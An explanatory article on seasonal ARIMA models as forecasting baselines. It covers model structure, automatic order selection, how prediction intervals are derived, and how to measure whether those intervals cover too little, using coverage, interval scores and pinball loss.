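# Seasonal ARIMA as a baseline for probabilistic forecasting, and why its prediction intervals can cover too little

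## What is a seasonal ARIMA model, and why is it used as a baseline?

A seasonal ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, or SARIMA, forecasts a series of regular measurements, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand, from the series' past values and past forecast errors. The model is linear and allows for a trend and a pattern that repeats every year, week or day. Each forecast comes with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, often 80% or 95%. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the method in a 1970 book. Forecasters still use these models widely, both to make forecasts and as a baseline for newer methods.

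### From a monthly series to an equation

The monthly count of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960 is a standard teaching example. The count rises over the years and peaks every summer, and the peaks grow with the overall level. Analysts usually take logarithms first, which turns swings proportional to the level into swings of roughly constant size. The repeating yearly pattern is an example of seasonality, which Penn State's *Seasonal Models* defines as a regular pattern of changes that recurs after a fixed number of periods. That number is the season length, $m$. For a yearly pattern, $m$ is 12 in monthly data and 4 in quarterly data.

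Lag $k$ of a series is its value $k$ steps earlier. Statisticians write lags with a backshift operator $B$, which moves a series back one step, so that $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t = y_{t-12}$. This notation lets us multiply lag patterns like ordinary polynomials.

Two kinds of subtraction remove the trend and the yearly pattern. An ordinary difference, $(1-B)y_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, is the change since last month. A seasonal difference, $(1-B^{12})y_t = y_t - y_{t-12}$, is the change since the same month last year. Applying both gives $y_t - y_{t-1} - y_{t-12} + y_{t-13}$. For July, that is this year's change from June to July minus last year's.

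The subtraction is meant to produce a stationary series, one whose statistical behaviour does not depend on the date. The University of New Mexico's *ARIMA models* describes such a series as roughly horizontal, with constant variance and no pattern predictable far ahead. One ordinary and one seasonal difference are usually enough. Wiley (2014), in *Time Series Analysis and Prediction Intervals*, calls two ordinary differences rare in seasonal models and two seasonal differences very rare. Economic and social series may never become truly stationary, however often one differences them, so the analyst has to judge when a series is close enough.

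What remains after differencing still has short-term structure, and two sorts of term describe it. Autoregressive terms relate the current value to earlier values. Moving-average terms relate it to earlier innovations, the unpredictable shocks that enter the process at each step (the name is unfortunate, since nothing is averaged in the everyday sense). Each sort has an ordinary version at lags 1, 2, 3 and a seasonal version at lags $m$, $2m$ and so on. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, put the pieces together as the ARIMA$(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)_m$ model:

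$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

The left side takes $d$ ordinary differences of the series $y_t$, then $D$ seasonal ones, and applies two autoregressive polynomials to the result. The polynomial $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1B - \dots - \phi_pB^p$ contains the $p$ ordinary autoregressive coefficients, and $\Phi(B^m)$ contains the $P$ seasonal ones. On the right, the constant $c$ produces a steady drift when the model has one difference, and the innovation $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The moving-average polynomials $\theta(B) = 1 + \theta_1B + \dots + \theta_qB^q$ and $\Theta(B^m)$ describe the effects of earlier innovations. None of the four polynomials may have a root inside the unit circle. This condition stops the effect of a shock on the differenced series from exploding in the autoregressive case, and lets the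 forecaster recover the innovations from the observations in the moving-average case.

A seasonal ARIMA model stays small because it multiplies the seasonal and ordinary polynomials instead of giving every lag its own coefficient. According to Wiley, the model can use values up to $p + Pm$ steps back and shocks up to $q + Qm$ steps back, but $p+P+q+Q$ coefficients determine the weights on all these lags. In practice, $p$, $P$, $q$ and $Q$ are each usually 0, 1 or 2, according to edX's *The ARIMA Model*.

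### The airline model

The best-known member of the family takes its name from the passenger series. It has one difference of each kind, one moving-average term of each kind and no autoregressive terms, which makes it $(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$:

$$(1-B)(1-B^{12})\,y_t = (1+\theta B)(1+\Theta B^{12})\,\varepsilon_t$$

Signs differ between textbooks and programs. Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, writes the same model with minus signs on the right, while the statistical language R uses plus signs, so a coefficient of 0.4 in one place can be −0.4 in another. Multiplying out the R version gives a recursion:

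$$y_t = y_{t-1} + y_{t-12} - y_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \Theta\,\varepsilon_{t-12} + \theta\Theta\,\varepsilon_{t-13}$$

In *ARIMA Models in R*, Stoffer fits it to the logged passenger counts and estimates $\theta$ at −0.40 and $\Theta$ at −0.56, so the last coefficient is about 0.22.

As an invented example of the recursion, suppose 600,000 people flew last July, 500,000 last June and 550,000 this June. June grew by 10%, so the three past values give 660,000 for this July. Suppose also that this June came in about 5% above its forecast, while last year's June and July forecasts were on target. The term $\theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$ then lowers the forecast by 0.40 × 5%, or 2%, to about 647,000. In effect, two fifths of June's surprise is temporary under the model and the rest persists. July's innovation, $\varepsilon_t$, is unknown, so the point forecast sets it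 to zero. The prediction interval comes from the likely size of that innovation and any later ones.

### Choosing the orders by hand

Box and Jenkins proposed a cycle of identification, estimation and checking. Identification means deciding how much to difference the series and then reading the orders off two plots. One shows the autocorrelations, which are the correlations between the series and its own lags, and the other shows the partial autocorrelations, which are the same correlations with the influence of the lags in between removed. In monthly data, a seasonal moving-average term produces a single spike at lag 12 in the autocorrelations and a gradual decay at lags 12, 24 and 36 in the partial autocorrelations. With a seasonal autoregressive term, the decay is in the autocorrelations and the spike is in the partial autocorrelations, as the textbook chapter *Seasonal ARIMA models* explains.

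Stoffer's analysis of the passenger series follows this cycle. After both differences are taken, the seasonal lags show the moving-average pattern. At the short lags, the autocorrelations and partial autocorrelations both tail off, which suggests a mixture of terms, so he starts with $(1,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$. He then estimates the coefficients, a step usually done by maximum likelihood. The autoregressive coefficient is 0.20 with a standard error of 0.25, effectively indistinguishable from zero, so he drops it and refits. This gives the airline model, and both of its coefficients are more than four standard errors from zero.

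Analysts then check the residuals, which are the fitted model's one-step errors on the data used to fit it and serve as estimates of the innovations. The residuals should be uncorrelated and have a steady spread. Analysts plot them and often run a Ljung–Box test, which combines the autocorrelations at several lags into one statistic. If the residuals fail these checks, the analyst goes back to the plots.

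### Choosing the orders by software

Choosing a model from plots takes judgement and time for every series. Hyndman and Khandakar observe that businesses commonly need to forecast more than a thousand product lines at least monthly, and may have nobody trained to do it. Their algorithm, the basis of the AutoARIMA programs that most benchmarks now run, replaces the plots with statistical tests and a search over candidate models.

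The algorithm first uses a version of the Canova–Hansen test to decide whether the seasonal pattern changes enough over time to need a seasonal difference. It then repeats KPSS tests to choose the number of ordinary differences, stopping at the first insignificant result. Hyndman and Khandakar chose tests that both default to no further differencing because they think unnecessary differencing harms forecasts and widens prediction intervals.

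For the remaining orders the program minimises Akaike's information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\log L + 2(p+q+P+Q+k),$$

where $L$ is the maximised likelihood and $k$ is 1 if the model has a constant and 0 otherwise. Better fit lowers the criterion and every extra coefficient raises it. The likelihood belongs to the differenced data, so AIC values at different levels of differencing are not comparable, and this is why the tests have to come first.

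Fitting every candidate would be slow. There are 480 possible models even with $p$ and $q$ up to 3 and $P$ and $Q$ up to 1, and the default limits are 5 for $p$ and $q$ and 2 for $P$ and $Q$. The program therefore fits four simple models, keeps the best and tries up to seventeen variations on it, most of which raise or lower one or two orders by one. Whenever a variation has a lower AIC, the search restarts from it, and it stops when no variation is better. For twenty years of log-transformed monthly visitor numbers to Australia, the search selected $(1,0,1)(0,1,2)_{12}$ with drift.

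An experienced analyst would not always pick the model with the lowest AIC. In Wiley's example, which uses counts of users connected to an internet server over 100 minutes, the model with the lowest AIC is non-seasonal and has nine autoregressive and moving-average coefficients. A model with three has an AIC only 0.85 higher. Wiley considers any gap up to 2 good and would look at the smaller model first. The automatic search does not favor smaller models in this way, and its prediction intervals do not account for the model having been chosen by a search.

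The AutoARIMA procedure also varies between software packages. The R package described in CRAN's *Forecasting Models for Tidy Time Series* minimises the AIC with a small-sample correction by default and caps $p+q+P+Q$ at 6. The Python package StatsForecast caps the sum at 5 (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026, *Foundation or Formula?*). Two benchmarks that both report AutoARIMA results may therefore have fitted different models to the same series.

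### What the intervals assume

A point forecast can be serviceable when the model is only roughly right. The usual interval needs more:

1. The form is correct. The orders, the differencing and the linear structure match the process that generates the data, and go on matching it over the forecast horizon.
2. The innovations are independent, so that past shocks carry no information about the next one, including information about its size.
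3. Their variance is constant.
4. Their distribution is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve.

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, describes the most common intervals as theoretical formulae conditional on a best-fitting model, and adds that anyone who relies on normality needs to check it. Hyndman and Khandakar note that constant variance is "not always appropriate". Their remedy for the Australian visitor series is to fit the model to logarithms and transform the interval back, as with the airline passengers. But when forecasting is automatic, often nobody looks at the residuals of individual series.

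### What a baseline is for

An average error of 40 megawatts is hard to judge by itself, so forecasters compare it with the error of a baseline, a simple method run on the same data. The comparison shows whether a more elaborate method improves the forecast enough to justify the added complexity. The simplest baseline for seasonal data is seasonal naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season.

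Benchmarks score methods relative to seasonal naive. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) computes a skill score for each method across 100 forecasting tasks. It divides the method's error on each task by seasonal naive's, takes the geometric mean of the ratios and subtracts it from one. A score of 0.3 means errors about 30% lower than seasonal naive's. The leaderboard compared 29 methods this way by September 2026, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). When a method crashes or runs out of time on a task, the benchmark gives it seasonal naive's error there, so a slow AutoARIMA run can be scored on seasonal naive's forecasts instead of its own.

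In the notation above, seasonal naive is itself a seasonal ARIMA model, $(0,0,0)(0,1,0)_m$ without a constant. It has no coefficients to estimate, and it ignores everything observed since the same point in the previous seasonal cycle. In the invented example, it would forecast 600,000 passengers for July, even though passenger numbers had just grown by 10% in June. A fuller seasonal ARIMA model uses that growth, so it is a more demanding baseline, and it takes little extra effort. The airline model has only three unknown numbers, $\theta$, $\Theta$ and $\sigma^2$. It gives a full predictive distribution, so a benchmark can score its quantiles as well as its point forecasts. Free software for fitting these models is available in both R and Python.

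The model also needs no training corpus, because it is fitted to each series separately. *OpenMHC* (2026), a benchmark of data from wearable devices, fits its statistical baselines separately to each participant and channel, and describes this as standard practice. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) ran 17 baselines on 144,000 series. According to *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026), the statistical ones include AutoARIMA, seasonal naive and automatic exponential smoothing, another classical method, which forecasts from weighted averages of past values.

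AutoARIMA can also be hard to beat. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes and compared classical methods with TimesFM-3, a time-series foundation model that Google released in August 2026. Such a model is a large neural network trained on many series and then applied to new ones without refitting. TimesFM-3's point forecasts were clearly more accurate than those of every classical method except AutoARIMA. Of the significant differences between those two, 11 favored TimesFM-3 and 9 favored AutoARIMA. But Hyndman and Khandakar report that exponential smoothing did better than AutoARIMA on the seasonal series of the M3 forecasting competition. Hyndman guessed that the large number of ARIMA models to choose from does harm by adding uncertainty about which one to use.

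AutoARIMA also needs enough history to detect seasonality. Some of the simulated series came from a monthly seasonal ARIMA process, so the true model was among those AutoARIMA could choose. With 24 months of history, it chose a seasonal model for none of these series. Its mean absolute scaled error (the average error divided by seasonal naive's average error on the history) was 2.28, against 1.32 for TimesFM-3. Seasonal naive stayed between 1.01 and 1.05 at every length of history. With 48 months or more, AutoARIMA found the seasonal structure, and its errors were 21 to 24% lower than those of TimesFM-3.

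### When the baseline is too easy

The choice of baseline can determine how good a new method looks. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites earlier work on persistence forecasts, which repeat the last value. That work found that using them as the baseline substantially changed how well more advanced models appeared to perform, particularly where seasonal patterns were strong. Persistence forecasts ignore seasonal patterns such as a December rise in retail sales, so beating them in retail is not much of an achievement.

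Some settings can make seasonal ARIMA easier to beat as a baseline. In the Python library aeon, leaving the season length at 1 switches off the seasonal part of AutoARIMA even when the user has asked for it. Some studies also shorten the history to save computing time. *OpenMHC* cuts each history to its last 336 hourly values, which cover fourteen daily cycles but only two weekly ones. *CLOUDADV* (2026), on choosing the size of cloud servers, fits AutoARIMA to the latest 200 observations, just over four days of half-hourly data. These limits may be reasonable, and they may have reduced accuracy only slightly. Still, the scores are for a seasonal ARIMA model fitted to a short history, which readers can't tell from the model's name in a results table.

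A baseline is sometimes weak because of a flaw in its code. On 96-month seasonal series, Ebrahim and colleagues found that automatic exponential smoothing had a scaled error of 2.41 in the Python library StatsForecast and 1.04 in R, because the Python optimiser had chosen a poor value for one smoothing parameter. TimesFM-3 scored 1.12 on those series, so its error was less than half that of the Python version but about 8% higher than that of the R version.

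## How does the model turn past errors into a prediction interval?

The width of a seasonal ARIMA interval depends on the residuals, which show how large a one-step shock usually is, and the coefficients, which determine how much of each shock carries over into later months. One step ahead, only the size of the shock matters. On the log scale, the invented July forecast of about 647,000 passengers will miss by July's shock, which has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus $1.96\sigma$. The forecaster estimates $\sigma$ from the residuals. *Forecasting: Principles and Practice* (Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, 2018) gives this rule for all ARIMA models, whatever their orders. Further ahead, the forecast error combines several unknown shocks, and the forecaster has to work out how they add up.

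### How shocks accumulate

Let $T$ be the forecast origin, the last time point the forecaster has seen, and let $h$ be the horizon, the number of steps ahead. Leaving aside any constant, the future value is a weighted sum of shocks, some still to come and some already past:

$$y_{T+h} = \underbrace{\varepsilon_{T+h} + \psi_1\varepsilon_{T+h-1} + \dots + \psi_{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}}_{\text{after the origin}} \;+\; \underbrace{\psi_h\varepsilon_T + \psi_{h+1}\varepsilon_{T-1} + \dots}_{\text{up to the origin}}$$

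The coefficients are the psi weights. The weight $\psi_j$ is the share of a shock that still affects the series $j$ steps later, and $\psi_0 = 1$ because a shock has its full effect in its own month. The forecaster can recover the shocks up to the origin from the data and sets the later ones to zero. So the point forecast is the sum of the past terms, and the forecast error is the sum of the future ones:

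$$y_{T+h} - \hat y_{T+h|T} = \sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j\,\varepsilon_{T+h-j}$$

When the series needs differencing, the effects of old shocks never fade, so the infinite sum over past shocks does not converge. Dufour (2008), in *Forecasting of stationary and ARIMA processes*, avoids this problem by subtracting the forecast equation from the model equation. The observations and shocks up to the forecast origin appear in both equations and cancel, which leaves the same expression for the error.

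To find the weights, one writes $\psi(B) = 1 + \psi_1B + \psi_2B^2 + \dots$ and matches the powers of $B$ on the two sides of

$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,\psi(B) = \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B).$$

For a model with a single autoregressive coefficient $\phi$ and no differencing, this gives $\psi_j = \phi^j$. If $\phi$ is 0.5, half of a shock remains after one step and a quarter after two.

The innovations are independent and have the same variance, so the variance of their weighted sum is the sum of the separate variances:

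$$\sigma_h^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + \psi_1^2 + \psi_2^2 + \dots + \psi_{h-1}^2\right)$$

If the innovations are also Gaussian, so is the forecast error, and the interval is

$$\hat y_{T+h|T} \pm z\,\sigma_h.$$

The multiplier $z$ is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval. Every nominal level uses the same $\sigma_h$, so if $\sigma_h$ is 20% too small, the 80% and 95% intervals are both 20% too narrow. The formula also treats the estimated coefficients as exact.

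### The airline model month by month

With the airline model's coefficients rounded to −0.4 and −0.6, the moving-average side is $(1-0.4B)(1-0.6B^{12})$, and dividing by the two differences gives

$$\psi(B) = \frac{1-0.4B}{1-B}\cdot\frac{1-0.6B^{12}}{1-B^{12}} = (1 + 0.6B + 0.6B^2 + \dots)(1 + 0.4B^{12} + 0.4B^{24} + \dots).$$

The left bracket describes the level of the series, where 60% of a shock remains permanently. The right bracket describes the seasonal pattern, where 40% of a shock returns in the same month of every later year. Multiplying the brackets gives weights of 0.6 at lags 1 to 11, 1.0 at lag 12 and 0.84 at lags 13 to 23.

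If passenger numbers in January come in 10% above forecast, the model raises its forecasts for February to December by about 6%. It raises next January's forecast by the full 10%, with 6% from the level and 4% from the seasonal pattern. It raises forecasts for the months after that by 8.4%, because it also adds 40% of the 6% rise in the level to the seasonal pattern.

Squaring and adding the weights gives the spread of the forecast error:

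| Horizon (months) | Weight added at this horizon | Variance ÷ $\sigma^2$ | Standard deviation ÷ $\sigma$ | 95% half-width ÷ $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 4.96 | 2.23 | 4.37 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 5.96 | 2.44 | 4.78 |
| 24 | 0.84 | 13.72 | 3.70 | 7.26 |

For the first twelve months, the variance is $[1 + (h-1)\times 0.6^2]\,\sigma^2$. Chatfield gives the same formula for simple exponential smoothing with a smoothing parameter of 0.6. The seasonal term does not affect the spread in these months, because the value from one year before each of them is already known.

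The standard deviation rises by $0.08\sigma$ from month 11 to month 12, but by $0.21\sigma$ from month 12 to month 13. If the origin is December, month 13 is the January after next. Its forecast depends on the coming January, which the forecaster has not seen either. Any surprise in that month will shift both the level and the seasonal figure for January, so it counts with a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.6. The increase from month 13 to month 14 is smaller, at $0.14\sigma$, but still larger than any in the second half of the first year.

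Each of these intervals applies to a single month. Chatfield warns that with a separate 95% interval for each month of the coming year, the chance that at least one outcome falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. With twelve independent errors, it would be 46%. The errors here are correlated because forecasts from the same origin share most of their unknown shocks. Dufour's formula for the covariance between horizons gives a correlation of 0.88 between the errors at months 12 and 13 in this example. The chance of at least one miss is therefore below 46%, but misses tend to occur in consecutive months.

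### Why differencing decides the long-run width

In a stationary model the psi weights shrink towards zero, so the sum of their squares approaches a limit and the interval stops widening. With a single autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, the standard deviation of the forecast error levels off at $1.15\sigma$. At long horizons the forecast is the mean of the series, and its error has the same standard deviation as the series. The lecture notes *Forecasting*, from Florida State University, contrast this with models that have any differencing, ordinary or seasonal. In those models the weights do not shrink to zero, and the interval widens without limit.

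The simplest differenced model is the random walk, $(0,1,0)$, in which every weight is 1 and the forecast standard deviation $h$ steps ahead is $\sigma\sqrt h$. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos apply it to the Dow Jones index, using a last value of 3830 and a residual standard deviation of 22. The 95% interval runs from 3787 to 3873 one step ahead and from 3694 to 3966 ten steps ahead, which is about three times as wide.

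Seasonal naive widens in steps. Its weights are 1 at whole multiples of the season length and 0 elsewhere, so with monthly data its interval has the same width for the first twelve months, then grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and stays there for the next twelve. The following table compares the forecast standard deviations of four models, each as a multiple of that model's own $\sigma$:

| Model | 1 month | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
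|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoregressive term of 0.95, no differencing | 1.00 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 3.20 |
| Seasonal naive, $(0,0,0)(0,1,0)_{12}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| Random walk, $(0,1,0)$ | 1.00 | 3.46 | 4.90 | 7.75 |
| Airline model, $(0,1,1)(0,1,1)_{12}$ | 1.00 | 2.23 | 3.70 | 8.90 |

A fitted seasonal naive model usually has a larger $\sigma$ than a fitted airline model, so its small multiples of $\sigma$ do not necessarily give narrower intervals in passengers.

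The autoregressive model's forecast keeps 95% of last month's deviation from the mean, while the random walk's keeps all of it. Their one-step forecasts and residuals are nearly the same, so the two models are hard to tell apart on a short history. After five years, however, the random walk's interval is 2.4 times as wide. At that horizon, the random walk's intervals are far too wide if the series returns to its mean, and the autoregressive model's are far too narrow if it doesn't.

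AutoARIMA makes this choice with a unit-root test. A borderline test result can therefore affect the width of a five-year interval more than all the remaining coefficients combined, and the interval doesn't show that the result was close.

More differencing makes the interval grow faster, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos explain in *Non-seasonal ARIMA models*. With two ordinary differences and no other terms, the weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the standard deviation reaches $25.5\sigma$ after twelve steps. The airline model's interval grows in a similar but milder way. The seasonal difference $1-B^{12}$ has $1-B$ as a factor, so taking one difference of each kind includes two ordinary differences. A shock then changes the projected yearly growth as well as the level, so the weights rise from 0.6 in the first year to 0.84 in the second and 1.08 in the third. At long horizons the variance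 grows roughly as the cube of the horizon, whereas a random walk's variance grows in proportion to the horizon.

For example, the textbook chapter *Seasonal ARIMA models* fits a $(0,1,3)(0,1,1)_4$ model to a quarterly index of European retail trade. The point forecasts continue the recent trend for three years, but the prediction intervals are large and widen quickly. According to the chapter, this shows that the index could start rising or falling at any time.

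### From the log scale back to passengers

The calculation so far gives limits on the scale on which the model was fitted. For the passenger series that scale is logarithmic, so the forecaster exponentiates both limits to get an interval for the passenger count. This does not change the coverage, because the exponential function is increasing, so the count lies between the exponentiated limits exactly when its logarithm lies between the original ones.

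*Time Series Analysis and Forecasting of Air Passengers* fits the airline model in R and obtains a $\sigma^2$ of 0.001371, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.037, or 3.7%. The root mean square of the residuals in the same output is lower, at 0.035, because it divides the sum of squared residuals by all 144 months in the series. For $\sigma^2$, R divides by 129, which is 144 minus the 13 months lost to differencing and the 2 estimated coefficients. An interval computed from the root mean square would be about 5% too narrow.

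With $\sigma$ at 0.037, the 95% interval for the invented July forecast of 647,000 runs from about 602,000 to 696,000, or 45,000 below the forecast to 49,000 above it. This asymmetry grows with the horizon. At 24 months, with the round coefficients used above, the limits are 24% below the forecast and 31% above it. For a forecast of 700,000, the interval runs from 535,000 to 916,000.

Logs also make the width proportional to the forecast. Suppose the model forecasts from December and predicts 650,000 passengers for July and 430,000 for November. The 95% interval is about 168,000 wide in July and 134,000 wide in November, even though November is four months further away. A model fitted to the raw counts would give November the wider interval. Chatfield describes similar behavior in the multiplicative version of Holt–Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with trend and seasonality. Its intervals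 tend to be wider near a seasonal peak, which he considers intuitively reasonable.

The logarithm belongs to a wider family, the Box–Cox transformations,

$$w_t = \frac{y_t^\lambda - 1}{\lambda},$$

with the natural logarithm as the case $\lambda = 0$. A value of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the shape of the series unchanged, and values in between shrink large swings less strongly than logs do. In *Transformations and adjustments*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos choose 0.30 for Australia's monthly electricity demand, while R's automatic function picks 0.265. They advise choosing a simple value, since forecasts are not very sensitive to $\lambda$. But they add that a transformation can have a large effect on the prediction intervals even when it hardly changes the forecasts. Comparing point forecasts with and without logs is therefore a poor way to decide whether the logs matter.

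Exponentiating the point forecast gives the median of the predictive distribution, because half of the outcomes lie above it and half below on both the log scale and the original scale. The mean is higher because the upper tail is longer. The textbook's correction for logs multiplies the median by $1 + \sigma_h^2/2$, which for the airline model adds less than 0.1% at one month and about 0.9% at 24 months.

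The difference matters when someone adds forecasts together, for example regional sales to get a national total, because medians, unlike means, do not add up. The same model can give different point forecasts in R, because the older forecast package returns the median unless the user asks for the correction, while its successor fable applies the correction automatically. The interval's limits do not change, because the correction applies only to the mean.

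### Intervals for an observation and for the mean

A prediction interval gives a range for a single future observation, whereas a confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely the data estimate the expected value. With 100 independent measurements that have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2 units either side of the average, while the 95% prediction interval for the next measurement extends 19.7 units either side. If the confidence interval were used as a prediction interval, it would contain only about 15% of new measurements.

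The prediction interval is the point forecast plus or minus $z\,\sigma_h$. If the coefficients are treated as known, the expected future value is the point forecast and has no uncertainty, so the interval's whole width comes from future shocks.

Statisticians and econometricians often use different names for these intervals. Chatfield prefers "prediction interval" because statisticians usually reserve "confidence interval" for fixed but unknown quantities. Many econometricians use "confidence interval" for future values too. Hyndman once asked the econometrician Clive Granger why he did this, and Granger dismissed the objection as fussing about trivialities.

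The labels in statsmodels, a widely used Python library, can mislead. The reference page for the method that returns the limits describes it as "Confidence interval construction for the predicted mean", but later describes the output as the lower and upper limits of the prediction interval. The example script, *statespace_forecasting.py*, also calls the limits confidence intervals.

Chad Fulton, a statsmodels developer, wrote on the project's mailing list that the library's ARIMA intervals are for a future observation. He said they include the uncertainty from future shocks but not the uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. He was replying to a user posting as Timmy Jimmy (2022, *Inconsistency in Confidence Interval Terminology in statsmodel*), who had asked which kind of interval the ARIMA functions return and pointed out that the library's exponential smoothing models label the equivalent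 columns as prediction intervals. Another developer, Josef, agreed that if the ARIMA intervals are for a future observation, the "mean" in their column names is misleading.

So the statsmodels intervals are prediction intervals, and a benchmark can score them against actual outcomes. Fulton also mentioned a newer option, `signal_only`, which leaves out the observation's own error term, so it is worth checking that it is off. A quick test for any package is whether the 95% interval for the one-step forecast, on the scale of the fitted model, extends about 1.96 times the estimated $\sigma$ on either side of the forecast. For the logged passenger series, that distance is 0.073.

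## How can one tell whether an interval is too narrow?

A 95% interval is too narrow if more than 5% of outcomes fall outside it in the long run. One outcome is not enough to tell, since even a correct 95% interval for the number of passengers in July misses one July in twenty on average. The forecaster needs many intervals with known outcomes, and a way to summarise them.

### Coverage and width

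Let $[l_i, u_i]$ be the $i$-th of $n$ intervals and $y_i$ the outcome. The two basic measures are

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{l_i \le y_i \le u_i\}, \qquad \text{mean width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i - l_i),$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the outcome is inside the interval and 0 if it is outside.

A forecaster can cover about 95% of outcomes with useless intervals, by giving one from zero to infinity nineteen times out of twenty and an absurdly small one the twentieth time. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore distinguishes calibration from sharpness. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject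 to calibration.

In their simulation, each outcome is the sum of a signal and some noise, both standard normal. The ideal forecaster sees the signal and allows only for the noise. The "climatological" forecaster ignores the signal and always issues the same distribution, with variance 2. Both forecasters' 95% intervals cover 95% of outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's intervals are 3.92 wide, while the climatological forecaster's are 5.54 wide. The ideal forecaster's intervals are better because they are narrower and still have the right coverage.

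Without that condition, a narrower interval can be worse. Chatfield describes a series that two models fitted plausibly, one with differencing and one without. The differenced model gave much wider intervals. The series then rose sharply, both models' point forecasts were poor, and the wider intervals were the realistic ones.

### The interval score and the pinball loss

The interval score combines width and misses in one number. For an interval with nominal level $1-\alpha$ it is

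$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\},$$

and lower is better. At 95%, $\alpha$ is 0.05 and each unit by which the outcome misses costs 40. The invented July interval, from 602,000 to 696,000 passengers, scores 94,000 if the outcome is inside. If 710,000 people fly, the miss of 14,000 adds 560,000 to the score. At the 80% level, each unit would cost only 10.

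The penalty of $2/\alpha$ means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the limits they believe are correct. Raising the upper limit by one passenger always adds 1 to the width, and it reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ whenever the outcome is above the limit. The two effects balance on average when outcomes exceed the upper limit with probability $\alpha/2$, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. Likewise, the best lower limit is the one that outcomes fall below with probability $\alpha/2$.

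For Gaussian errors with unit variance, a correct 95% interval has an expected score of 4.68. An interval half as wide covers only 67% of outcomes and scores 8.88, while one twice as wide covers nearly all outcomes and scores 7.84. Small errors in width raise the score only slightly. An interval that is 20% too narrow scores 5.14, just 10% worse than the correct one, although it covers only 88% of outcomes.

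The pinball loss does the same job for a single quantile. If $q$ is the forecast of the quantile at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(q;y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.975$, the pinball loss per unit is 39 times as large for an outcome above the forecast quantile as for one below it. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses of the two limits, multiplied by $2/\alpha$. Benchmarks often average the pinball loss over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. The widest interval this average covers is the 80% one, so a model's 95% intervals could be badly wrong without affecting its result.

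A method can score well even when its intervals are too narrow. Suppose one method has errors with standard deviation 1 and intervals 20% too narrow, and another has errors with standard deviation 1.3 and correct intervals. The first gets the better (lower) score, 5.14 against 6.08, despite its 88% coverage, because its point forecasts are more accurate. That ranking may suit a user choosing between the two methods, but coverage has to be reported beside it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate measures of calibration for this reason.

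### Too narrow, or in the wrong place

An interval can also miss too often because its centre is off. Chatfield notes that the usual formula assumes an unbiased point forecast. Let $r$ be the assumed standard deviation divided by the true one, and let $b$ be the average amount by which outcomes exceed the forecast, in true standard deviations. With Gaussian errors, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval is

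$$\Phi(1.96\,r - b) - \Phi(-1.96\,r - b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The expected scores below are for a true standard deviation of 1.

| $r$ | $b$ | Coverage | Outcomes above | Outcomes below | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 95.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.68 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 88.3% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 5.14 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 88.3% | 11.3% | 0.3% | 6.16 |
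| 0.80 | 0.75 | 78.3% | 20.7% | 1.0% | 7.93 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 5.64 |

An interval that is 20% too narrow and one with the right width but a bias of 0.75 both cover 88.3%, so distinguishing them requires looking at the misses. These are split evenly between the two sides for the narrow interval, but nearly all fall on one side for the biased interval. Extra width can also hide a bias, as in the last row, where coverage is slightly above 95% but the score is 21% worse than that of the correct interval.

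A more precise check is to divide each forecast error by the standard deviation the model assumed for it. These standardised errors should have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In general, their mean is $b/r$ and their standard deviation is $1/r$, so the narrow interval in the table gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and the misplaced one gives 0.75 and 1.

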